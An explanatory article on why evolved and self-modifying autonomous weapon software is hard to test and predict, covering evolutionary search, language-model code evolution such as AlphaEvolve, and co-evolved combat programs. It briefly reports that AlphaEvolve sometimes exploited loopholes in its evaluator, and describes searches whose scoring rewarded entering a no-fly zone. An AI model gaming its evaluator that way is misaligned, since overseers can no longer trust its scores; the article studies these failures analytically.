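# Testing and predicting autonomous weapon software that is evolved or modifies itself

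## What evolved and self-modifying weapon software is

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Programmers can write its software line by line, or a computer can train it by adjusting numerical parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A computer can also evolve the software by generating many candidates, running them in trials, scoring their behaviour with a rule called the fitness function, and varying the best of them to make the next generation. Each candidate is a program or a set of parameters. Evolved software is the product of many such rounds, and no person has designed it directly. Self-modifying software changes its own parameters, structure or code after release, in the mildest case by continuing to learn while it operates.

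Armed forces rely on tests before deployment to judge whether a weapon will behave acceptably, but these tests establish less when the weapon's software is evolved or modifies itself. Nobody planned the inner workings of an evolved program, so testers have no designer's reasoning to check it against. A self-modifying program may have changed since it was tested. Much of the research on these difficulties comes from civil aviation, robotics and ordinary software engineering, where systems don't face an enemy.

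### Autonomy, origin and change

The definition above follows the US Defense Department's, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It classifies weapons by the human operator's role, not by the machine's sophistication. A weapon is human-supervised if an operator can watch an engagement and halt it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Government experts meeting at the UN settled on similar wording for fully autonomous weapons in September 2026. Autonomous weapons are not new under this definition. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* gives as examples landmines and a ship-defence system from the 1960s that the US Navy still uses against incoming projectiles.

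Neither of those needs to learn anything. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the UN's disarmament research institute, separates autonomy, a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, its ability to work out the best course of action. It adds that people choose to grant machines autonomy, which does not arise simply because the machines become more intelligent. The UN talks have treated "self-learning and evolution" as a separate characteristic. France, however, has reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which makes self-modification part of the definition.

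Whether software changes after release is also independent of how it was made. An engineer could breed a steering program over ten thousand simulated chases and install the winner on a chip that nobody can rewrite. That program is evolved, but it will never change again. An autopilot written entirely by hand can include a routine that re-estimates how the aircraft handles after damage and resets its own controls in the air. Trained software can also be mistaken for software that keeps learning. Undark describes how the American company Fortem put its DroneHunter, a drone that nets other drones, through thousands of tests in which the software learned to tell drones from birds. That learning took place during development, and it doesn't show whether a DroneHunter over Ukraine learns anything further.

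A scale of four steps covers what can happen after release:

1. The software is frozen: code and parameters stay fixed until an approved update replaces them. Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of war, described a suitable example in a 2016 essay on the Oxford politics blog. Some missiles carry a stored picture of a target, fly to a location and scan it for a match. The picture differs from mission to mission, but the matching program does not.
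2. People retrain the software between missions. Technicians might collect a ship's radar recordings after a patrol, train the recognition model on them and load the new parameters before the ship sails again.
3. The software adjusts its own parameters during a mission, which engineers call learning in use or online learning. A counter-drone gun that revised its estimate of how targets swerve after every miss, with no technician involved, would belong here.
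4. The software rewrites its own code. An imaginary drone that met an unfamiliar jammer, composed a new navigation routine and switched to it in flight would be on this step.

The scale ranks kinds of change and is a poor guide to danger. A small shift in the threshold at which a recogniser labels an object a target (step three) could kill people, while a rewritten routine for storing flight logs (step four) might affect no one. Not all automatic code-writing belongs on step four. HACMS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, generated secure code for unmanned vehicles from formal mathematical models, but Roff noted that it does not learn in pursuit of a goal. If engineers generate code this way and don't change it after release, it is frozen software.

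### Verification, validation and testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. For example, the specification for a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, might forbid any strike outside a box of map coordinates. Engineers can verify this by feeding the software thousands of positions and confirming that it withholds fire at every one outside the box. A field trial with a jammer might then show that the munition misjudges its own position by two kilometres, so it strikes the wrong place even though its software meets the specification.

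Test and evaluation supplies the evidence for both. Testing means running the system, in simulation or on a range, and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging what the records imply for a commander's intended uses. A system's testability is how far a feasible set of trials can support a claim about its future behaviour, so it depends on the claim as much as on the system. A few hundred flights may be enough to show that a drone usually returns home, but far too few to show that it will never attack an ambulance.

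All such evidence applies only to a particular version of the software. After a change, engineers run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing when machine learning alters a system's operating state. Retesting is laborious but possible for software on the second step, because people have the new version before it is deployed. On the third and fourth steps, the software changes during the mission, when no tester is present.

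### Predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the UN institute (Holland Michel, 2020), distinguishes predictability from understandability. An AI system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow why it does so. A crew with long experience of a device may predict its behavior well without knowing why it works. An engineer may also understand every line of a program and still fail to foresee its output, because the output depends on a scene that nobody has yet observed.

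Predictability has a technical and an operational sense. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if someone can anticipate its individual actions. A drone that maps unexplored tunnels may perform exactly as well as it did in trials, yet nobody can list the turns it will take because nobody knows the tunnels. Some operational unpredictability is therefore unavoidable when people send an autonomous system into places they cannot foresee, and it does not indicate a fault. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines predictability as how far one can answer the question of what a system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect.

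According to Spazian and colleagues, predictability depends on the environment and on what the people involved can understand, and it is neither static nor universally measurable. For example, the developer of a recogniser may foresee that it will have trouble with snow when the soldier using it does not.

A system can be reliable on average and still be unpredictable in a single case. For example, a recogniser that mislabels 2% of vehicles, both on the test range and in the field, will make an average of 20 errors per 1,000 vehicles. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so the total will fall between roughly 11 and 29 about 95% of the time. A planner can therefore forecast the total quite well, but for any particular bus knows only that the recogniser has a 98% chance of labelling it correctly.

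Knowing the circumstances in which the errors occur would help. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two cases. If testing shows that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error, so the camera is unreliable near trees but fairly predictable. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat from a cluster of radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, calls failures of this type inevitable but impossible to anticipate.

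Assuming that errors are independent also understates the risk of these weapons, because drones with the same software share the same blind spots. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Undark that if one drone in a swarm of a thousand is prone to a mistake, the other 999 could be too. An error rate of 2% could then mean a long run of correct behaviour followed by a night on which the whole swarm attacks the wrong targets. The Australian defence scientist Reid (2016) concluded in *Unpredictable Outcome in Unstructured Environments* that good average performance does not matter if the users cannot withstand the first failure.

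### Roff's claim about learning weapons

Everything so far also applies to frozen software. Roff made a stronger claim about weapons that learn: they "cannot be adequately tested, verified or validated because they are constantly changing". A weapon that learns in use changes after testing, at times and in ways the testers did not choose, so the test results no longer describe the weapon that fires. She added that nobody knew how fast such a system would change in a complex environment. It would also need a constant supply of new sensor data, which an enemy could falsify.

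Her example is Gaak, a two-foot robot in an experiment with learning robots at the Magna Science Centre in South Yorkshire. In 2002, while unattended for fifteen minutes, it followed a barrier, found a gap and crossed a car park to the M1 motorway, where a motorist nearly hit it. The staff plainly had not predicted this. But the example is weaker than her argument, because it does not show that learning was the cause. A robot with fixed rules for following walls and moving through openings might have done the same.

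The argument applies to the third and fourth steps of the scale. It does not apply to the second if people test each retrained version before release, nor to an evolved program that its makers have frozen, which poses different problems. Even for learning weapons, the argument's force depends largely on what "adequately" means. Learning in use undermines the claim that a munition will recognise tanks as well as it did in its trials. The claim that it cannot fire outside a given area may still hold, provided a separate component enforces the limit and the learning process cannot alter that component.

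Test results for frozen software can also go out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how a model loses accuracy when conditions no longer match its training data, for example because an army changes its uniforms. Engineers call this drift. It is a large part of the case for learning weapons, because a system that adapts might stay accurate when a frozen one would not. Roff's claim is therefore about a trade-off in which the military gains a weapon that can keep up with the enemy but loses some of its ability to predict what that weapon will do.

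### What is publicly known in 2026

In 2016, Roff wrote that there was no evidence of learning weapons in combat. As of December 2026, a search of open sources finds no documented case of a fielded weapon that adjusts its own parameters during a mission, or of a weapon that rewrites its own code. Secrecy limits what one can infer from this. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed even ordinary lethal autonomous weapons.

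The closest documented system, the Aegis combat system, is on the second step because people retrain it between missions. US Navy ships use Aegis to detect, track and engage missiles and aircraft. *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), by Aegis's maker, Lockheed Martin, describes how crews download mission data and send it to a company centre ashore. Specialists there analyse the data with machine-learning tools and update the "weights" files, which hold the model's parameters. The new files help the radar tell real threats from false alarms. The article says Aegis "learns from every mission", which is a stronger claim than this procedure supports. Lockheed Martin says the processing takes hours, compared with weeks by hand, and that automated testing accompanies the updates. The company is also working on a kit that would move the processing aboard ship and bring learning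 close to real time. That would approach the third step, or reach it if the ship's system installed its own updates.

Other firms have announced similar aims. In June 2026, Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reported that Scaleout and AI Verse had partnered to keep improving counter-drone and surveillance models in the field. They intend to use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares the model changes instead of the raw recordings. In September, Saab and NestAI announced electronic-warfare sensors that should keep improving after delivery, according to Soldier Systems' *NestAI to Bring Adaptive AI into Electronic Warfare Platforms* (2026). Both announcements concern sensing, and neither is evidence that a weapon that learns by itself has been fielded. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries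 are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone with an experimental targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites a New York Times investigation. Operators had directed the drone towards an area, and Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that it selected the target there itself. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) reported that the module was trained to recognise gas tanks and to navigate by images of the terrain. These details suggest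 that developers trained the model before launch, and they show no sign that it learned in flight.

An earlier case is less certain. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that ten drones cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human making the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. A weapon that learned in flight would leave a larger gap in the record, because the parameters it was using when it attacked would usually be destroyed with the drone.

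Detailed accounts of weapons on the upper steps are so far hypothetical. Colijn and Podar imagine a self-adapting weapon that learns during a conflict to favour logistical targets and ends up attacking civilian bridges and power plants. Their scenario shows how such a failure could unfold, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is.

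## How evolutionary search produces a program

An engineer can evolve software without knowing how to write it. Computer scientists call the procedure an evolutionary algorithm:

```
make a starting population of N candidates
repeat:
    for each candidate c:
        run c in K trials and record its scores s1, s2, ..., sK
        f(c) = (s1 + s2 + ... + sK) / K
    if the best f reaches the target, or time has run out:
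        return the candidate with the highest f
    parents    = the candidates with the highest f
    children   = copies of the parents, changed by crossover and mutation
    population = parents + children
```

Before the loop starts, the engineer chooses a representation, the form that every candidate takes, such as a list of numbers or a program in some language. The search can only return something that the representation can express. The engineer then creates the starting population, usually at random, though a program that already works can also serve as the seed.

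Each candidate runs in K trials, mostly in simulation because a search can involve thousands of candidates. The fitness function turns each trial into a score, and a candidate's fitness is its average score:

f(c) = (1/K) × [s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + s_K(c)]

Averaging reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average over K independent trials has a standard deviation of σ/√K. Selection then picks the highest averages, which tend to belong to candidates that were lucky as well as good. Suppose 200 candidates are all equally good, single scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, and K is 10. Each average has a standard deviation of about 32 points, and the highest of the 200 will typically be about 87 points above the true level. If a developer cites the winner's fitness as evidence of its quality, the figure will be inflated unless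 it comes from fresh trials.

Selection can take the top few candidates. Many engineers prefer a tournament, which draws a handful at random and keeps the best of them, so that middling candidates have some chance of becoming parents. Mutation makes a small change to a copy of one parent, while crossover combines parts of two. The loop stops when a candidate reaches a target score or the search uses up its allotted computation, and the result may not be the best possible program. A population can settle around a mediocre design because every small change to it scores worse, so engineers often run the search dozens of times.

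### Two generations by hand

In one example, a simulated craft has to land on an airless moon where gravity is 2 m/s². It drops from rest, switches on its engine at a set height and slows at a constant rate. If it stops in mid-air, the engine cuts out and the craft falls the rest of the way. A candidate is a pair of numbers, the ignition height and the braking rate. Each candidate is tested in two trials, from 90 m and 110 m, and its score in each is 20 minus the touchdown speed in metres per second.

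Candidate B switches on at 40 m and brakes at 4 m/s². Starting from 90 m, it falls 50 m before ignition, so the square of its speed is 2 × 2 × 50 = 200. Braking brings it to rest after 200 / (2 × 4) = 25 m, which leaves it 15 m above the ground. It then falls and lands at √(2 × 2 × 15), or 7.7 m/s. The same calculation for the drop from 110 m gives 4.5 m/s, so Candidate B's fitness is (12.3 + 15.5) / 2 = 13.9.

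| Generation | Candidate | Ignition height (m) | Braking (m/s²) | Touchdown from 90 m (m/s) | Touchdown from 110 m (m/s) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 50 | 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| Start | B | 40 | 4 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
| Start | C | 30 | 2 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 7.5 |
| Start | D | 80 | 4 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 3.3 |
| First | E: A's height, B's braking | 50 | 4 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 10.1 |
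| First | F: B, ignition 5 m lower | 35 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Second | G: F, braking 2 m/s² harder | 35 | 6 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| Second | H: F, ignition 5 m lower | 30 | 4 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 |

C brakes too late and D much too early, so A and B become the parents. Crossover produces E, which is worse than either parent because it combines strong braking with early ignition, which suits weak braking. A mutation that lowers B's ignition height by 5 m produces F, the best candidate so far.

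F and B are the next parents. Both brake at 4 m/s², so crossing them could only reproduce one or the other, and both new candidates have to come from mutation. A's gentler way of landing disappeared after one generation, although it scored almost as well as B's. G does worse, but H has the highest fitness of any candidate so far, and the search returns H if it stops here.

But H is arguably a worse lander than F. F never touches down faster than 5.5 m/s, while H lands perfectly from 90 m but hits the ground at 8.9 m/s from 110 m. If the legs break at 6 m/s, F survives both trials and H only one. An engineer could keep H from outscoring F by scoring each candidate on its worst trial, but would have to think of that before the search began. Anyone writing a fitness function for a weapon would also have to decide how many good engagements can make up for one bad one.

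### What the search can vary

In the lander example, a person wrote the program and the search only set two numbers in it. This use of evolution changes the least, and the structure of the program stays readable. The search can also evolve a set of rules, such as "if the craft is below 50 m and falling faster than 5 m/s, fire the engine". Mutation then shifts a threshold or deletes a rule, and crossover exchanges rules between two sets.

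Genetic programming evolves the program itself. In its traditional form, each candidate is a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the ends of the branches. The American computer scientist John Koza did most to establish this form, starting in the late 1980s. The lander rule "fire when v × v ≥ 8 × h", where v is speed and h is height, is a tree with a comparison at the top and a multiplication on each side. Mutation replaces a branch with a random new one, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. With braking at 4 m/s², this rule lands the craft at zero speed from either height, so it beats every candidate in the table. The search above could not have found it, because two fixed numbers cannot express a rule that depends on speed.

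Evolution can also produce neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs through many weighted connections. The simplest method evolves the weights as a long list of numbers. Other methods evolve the structure too, often starting from a minimal network and adding units and connections. *Genetic lander*, an early experiment, evolved a network to soft-land a toy lunar module. Ordinary training was unsuitable because the experimenters had no examples of correct control for the network to copy, but evolution needed only a score for each landing. This is much of evolution's appeal for control problems, including military ones, where it is easier to recognise a good outcome than to specify every action leading to it. Candidates can also be scored in contests against each other, so the trials need not be fixed in advance.

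### Language models as the source of variation

Random changes work tolerably on numbers and small trees but badly on ordinary source code, where one wrong character usually stops the program from running. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to make the changes, since these models have learned from much existing code what a plausible edit looks like.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. A language model read earlier programs and wrote a new variant, and an automatic evaluator scored it. FunSearch produced new constructions for the cap set problem in mathematics, but it used millions of samples from the model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its successor, AlphaEvolve, in a white paper. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, and it needs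 only thousands of samples. Scoring one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing.

In each turn of its loop, AlphaEvolve draws one program from a database of scored programs as the parent and several others as inspiration, then puts them into a prompt with their scores. The language model replies with an edit that specifies a passage to find and the text to replace it. The system applies the edit, runs the resulting child program through the evaluator and stores it with its score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that the evaluator is the fitness function, a piece of code that the user normally provides, and reports that the system sometimes exploited loopholes in it.

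Both the language model and the selection of programs contribute to the result. Novikov and colleagues tested the effect of selection by giving the model the same starting program every time, instead of the best programs so far. Results were significantly worse on both of the mathematical problems they tried. But selection can contribute less than the word "evolution" suggests. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems and found that the most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical constants. When they took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the constants with a standard optimiser, allowing it 24 evaluations, the result equalled or beat the best program from the full run in 13 of 15 cases.

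The method is already in industrial use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system and reported that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines had been running in Google's data centres for over a year. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described evolved algorithms in critical parts of the company's infrastructure. In July 2026, Google made the system available to all its cloud customers, according to Beyer's *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026).

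### Evolved code against a trained network

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for a task closer to controlling a vehicle than job scheduling is. The task was LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a craft must settle on a landing pad. The program receives eight numbers, including position, speed, tilt and whether each leg is touching the ground. It can fire the left, right or main engine, or do nothing. A precise landing earns 100 to 140 points, a crash loses 100, and using fuel also loses points. An episode counts as a success if the total reaches 200.

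GPT-4o wrote the starting population of ten policies and all later variants. Each policy's fitness was its average reward over ten episodes, and a policy that crashed the software received the minimum score. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of asking the model for changes. The first followed FunSearch and showed GPT-4o programs in order from worse to better. The second, Evolution of Heuristics, used separate prompts for operations such as crossover and changes to parameters. The third, EvoEngineer, added statistics from the episodes, an analysis of failures and hints about the task. The baseline was PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a neural network's weights by trial and error.

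| Method | Average reward | Success rate | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 9 ± 34 | 22% | about 45 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | 6 ± 51 | 16% | about 45 |
| EvoEngineer | 67 ± 56 | 40% | about 45 |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | 144 | 70% | about 200 |
| PPO | 214 ± 27 | 60% | none |

The longer run used about a million simulation steps, the same as PPO. Guo and colleagues conclude that evolved code earned less reward but was more reliable where safety matters, because it landed successfully more often. Their figures make this doubtful. Every success earned at least 200 points, so successes contributed at least 140 points to the evolved policy's average of 144. Its failures therefore averaged at most about 12 points. If its successes averaged 250 points, its failures averaged about −105, which looks like crashes. On the same assumption, PPO's failures averaged +160, which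 looks like safe landings that narrowly missed the 200-point threshold. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that evolved policies tend to succeed decisively or fail completely.

The difference in success rate is also weak evidence, because 70% against 60% over ten episodes is a difference of one landing. The longer run has no reported spread across random seeds and no reported fresh trials of the winning policy, so luck may have inflated that policy's score. PPO ran with default settings. The experiment does show that a language model and a selection loop can produce a working controller of 59 lines, which is enough to make the method relevant to drones and munitions. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) had earlier proposed a related method, which evolves readable controllers with a model that handles more than text.

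### Why evolved programs can be hard to read

Evolved program trees often contain code that does nothing, such as a branch whose result the program multiplies by zero. Removing it would not raise the score, so selection leaves it in place. It may speed up the search, because it changes which offspring mutation and crossover are likely to produce. A reviewer can easily see that a branch had no effect in the trials, but it is much harder to show that it can never have one. A branch that stays inactive in every simulated landing from 90 m and 110 m might become active at 200 m.

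Language models write tidier code than random mutation does, but their programs can still grow as they evolve. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting one and had 70% more numerical constants. In competitive-programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, length hardly changed. Guo and colleagues report that more evolution shortened their lander program from 80 lines to 59, but their results table lists programs of 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs.

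Because nobody designed the program, a reviewer who asks why a threshold is 0.15 may learn only that this version outscored the others. Language models can give reasons for their changes, and EvoEngineer, for example, asks for a rationale with each one, but a change survives because of its score, whether or not the rationale is correct. Complete logs are of limited help. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. However, the winning program was usually only four to six edits from the starting one, so a patient reviewer could read its whole ancestry.

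Repeating the search usually gives a different program. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score and sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran and typically recovered 76% of the original score, but they almost never matched the original program. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *TurboEvolve* that this variation between runs makes it expensive to check whether an apparent improvement is real. If testers find a fault in a weapon's evolved guidance program, and the developers correct the fitness function and run the search again, the new program may share so little with the old one that the earlier test results are nearly worthless.

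In Georgiev and colleagues' work, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a mathematical object. These programs are not easy to interpret, but this hardly matters because anyone can check the object itself. With a weapon, testers need to check its behaviour in future engagements, which the program determines, and there is no separate product they can check instead.

Still, there is a good case that evolved source code is easier to inspect than a trained network. Google's seven-line scheduling rule gives each machine the score −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that a job needs and m is the share of its free memory. A job that needs 10% of each scores −2.2, while one that needs 10% of the processor and 50% of the memory scores −5.8. A reader can see that the rule avoids leaving machines with spare processors and no memory, but not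 why the four terms count equally. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose this rule over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict.

Google had other reasons to trust the rule. It tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. The rule also ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that can't run it. A weapon could similarly use an evolved rule to choose among options that separate software has already approved. But data centres have plentiful records of past demand that resemble future demand, and nobody is trying to defeat the scheduler.

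The evolved lander program can also be inspected. In the published excerpt, the rule for drifting to the right at middle altitude comes before the rule for tilt. A reviewer can therefore see that a craft drifting right at that altitude will fire its right engine however far it is tilted, and can test that situation. Nobody could find this by reading the roughly 10,000 parameters of the PPO network. Guo and colleagues say that engineers could formally verify such a policy, but did not do so themselves.

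How readable evolved code would be in a weapon depends on the task. The lander's code is readable partly because its inputs are eight exact numbers with obvious meanings. A munition that looks for vehicles receives millions of pixels, and no one has a short list of readable rules that reliably separates a tank from a tractor. Developers would probably use a trained network for recognition and evolve the code that acts on its output. The steering code might then be easy to read while the target recognition remained opaque.

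### Yampolskiy's argument that nobody evolves software

Until recently, there was a credible argument that evolving programs was impractical. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field's most celebrated results and concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and as evolved from scratch if there was no existing version of the program to start from. By this standard, he argued, the field's successes were optimisations of particular solutions. One system that its makers presented as an automatic programmer took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans".

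His main explanation was that the space of possible programs is enormous and discontinuous. Evolution works by small improvements, and a half-written program is usually no better than none. He also argued that computers were far too slow, citing an estimate that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest machines of the time managed about 10¹⁷. This second argument is weaker because the evolution of intelligence is a poor guide to what a sorting routine or an autopilot would require.

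Work since 2025 has overturned the claim about non-trivial software. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which an average programmer would not have done in an hour. The best general method had needed 49 since 1969. The discontinuity that Yampolskiy described is still an obstacle for random mutation, but the language model deals with it because its edits tend to turn one working program into another.

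His other two conditions are harder to judge. AlphaEvolve starts from a program that the user supplies. This can be as simple as a function that returns a constant, but Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* asks for code that already works correctly. Beyer describes the service as improving a baseline "rather than rewriting code from scratch". The evolved lander comes closer to meeting the condition, since the language model wrote even the first generation.

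Georgiev and colleagues usually spent no more than a few hours setting up a problem, but they found that experts in the subject got much better results. In one case, the system found a better construction after they told it only that one was known to exist. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts working for many months to find the constraints and scoring that would guide it to valid solutions. The model has also learned from code that people wrote, a form of human help that Yampolskiy did not anticipate in his conditions.

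Yampolskiy guessed that advanced AI would come first and would then make it possible to evolve software by serving as an intelligent fitness function. He was roughly right about the order, but so far AI has mainly generated the mutations, while people still write most of the fitness functions. He also asked how to score something like an operating system without human users to judge it, and that difficulty remains. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only problems that can be scored automatically. A simulator can easily measure how close a munition lands to its aim point, but it is much less clear how to score a decision to hold fire when the target might be a school bus.

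## Combat behaviour evolved against opponents

The lander's two trials never changed, so a higher score always meant better landings from the same two heights. A program that fights has no such fixed standard, because how well it does depends on whom it fights. In co-evolution the opponents are evolving too. The basic loop stays the same, but a candidate's fitness is now its average result r against the current opponents o₁ to oₙ:

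f(c) = (1/n) × [r(c, o₁) + r(c, o₂) + … + r(c, oₙ)]

A candidate's score changes when its opponents change. Engineers accept this because the opponents supply trials that nobody has to write. A developer who cannot list every tactic an enemy might use can let a second population search for those tactics.

### Winning without improving

Rock-paper-scissors shows what can go wrong. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and in each round the search finds the best reply to the latest champion.

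| Round | Champion to beat | New champion | Score against the old champion | Average score against all three moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0.5 |

Champions can recur in a cycle whenever A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C. The champion of round 4 can then be the champion of round 1 again, with none of the champions any better than the others. A chart of wins would still look like steady success, because every new champion wins.

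A common remedy is to make each candidate play all the earlier champions. In round 2 the candidates would face both rock and paper. Scissors would lose to rock and beat paper, for an average of 0.5, while paper would beat rock and draw with itself, for 0.75. Paper therefore stays champion. The cycle slows but doesn't stop, because no move beats both of the others.

A population can also overfit, meaning it adapts to the particular opponents it has met. If they only ever play rock, the population will settle on paper and win every match, so its training scores will not show that it loses to opponents that play scissors.

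Even a stable win rate is hard to interpret. Biology's Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep evolving just to keep up with others that are also evolving. Two populations that improve equally fast will each keep winning about half their fights, but so will two that have stopped improving or are both getting worse. To tell these cases apart, testers need opponents that took no part in the evolution.

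### Fighter manoeuvres and battle plans

Military researchers encountered this problem early. In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) evolved manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental fighter that could fly under control at angles where an ordinary aircraft would stall. They used a learning classifier system, a set of if-then rules from which a genetic algorithm breeds new ones, and scored the rules in simulated duels. In their earlier experiments, the opponent followed a fixed strategy. Test pilots judged the resulting manoeuvres favourably but considered the fixed opponent a limitation.

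Smith and colleagues then let both aircraft learn. Each developed interesting strategies, but the Red Queen effect made the results difficult to evaluate. The experiments were run in simulation and were meant to discover new tactics, not to control an aircraft in flight.

Porto and Fogel (2002), in *Evolving Command, Control, Communications, Computers, and Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (C4ISR) Decisions*, evolved plans instead of rules. They worked for Natural Selection, a California company, under a US Air Force contract. Their method, evolutionary programming, relies mainly on mutation and selection. The company had already connected it to two military simulators, ModSAF and JANUS. With ModSAF, the software paused the battle, recorded the situation and predicted what the enemy would do next. It then evolved plans against that prediction, sent the best one to ModSAF and restarted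 the battle. It could control both sides this way.

A plan's score therefore depended partly on a guess about the opponent. Porto and Fogel warn that a wrong guess can produce very poor plans, for example if the software assumes that the enemy mainly wants to survive when it is really laying a trap. The plans are then overfitted to the assumed enemy.

Porto and Fogel's new prototype was simpler, and its opponents did not evolve. One simulated aircraft had to visit two targets and return to base while avoiding three stationary missile sites. After 44 generations, the best route passed over both targets and stayed out of the missiles' range. Porto and Fogel then added a no-fly zone, with a penalty for entering it. After nine generations, the best route still crossed the zone because the credit for hitting a target outweighed the penalty. In the score displayed for that route, damage to the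 enemy contributed about 4.5 points and the only negative term subtracted about 0.5. By generation 206, the best route went around the zone. But a penalty of this kind only lowers a route's score and does not rule the route out, so a search that stops early may return a plan that enters the forbidden area.

Different random seeds produced quite different routes. In a test with a barrier midway between a vehicle and its goal, the vehicle went round the barrier clockwise in some runs and anticlockwise in others, and both routes were equally good. Users also could not replay a scenario exactly in ModSAF, because part of ModSAF's scheduling depended on the computer's clock. A regression test on such a system has to compare statistics from many runs, since two runs of unchanged software may differ. Porto and Fogel left comparisons with human players and military doctrine for later work. They proposed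 using the software as a planning aid or a training opponent, and the work they reported was all done in simulation.

### ALPHA

The best-known evolved air-combat program is ALPHA, which the American company Psibernetix developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes it as "currently a simulation tool" whose main purpose was to give pilots an opponent to train against.

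ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An aircraft might count as "far away" to a degree of 0.7 and "near" to a degree of 0.3, and the rules for both influence the decision in proportion. A fuzzy system normally needs a rule for every combination of categories, so six inputs with three categories each require 3⁶ = 729 rules. A genetic fuzzy tree divides the decision among small connected systems. If three systems take two of the six inputs each, they need 9 rules apiece, and a fourth that combines their outputs needs 27, for a total of 54. ALPHA had more than 150 inputs, far too many for a single table of rules. However, a tree may miss interactions between inputs in different branches.

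A learning program called EVE evolved all the branches together, scoring candidate controllers in simulated missions. At first the candidates fought an older controller from the Air Force laboratory. Later they fought versions of ALPHA itself, a staged form of co-evolution in which the opponents stay fixed while the candidates adapt.

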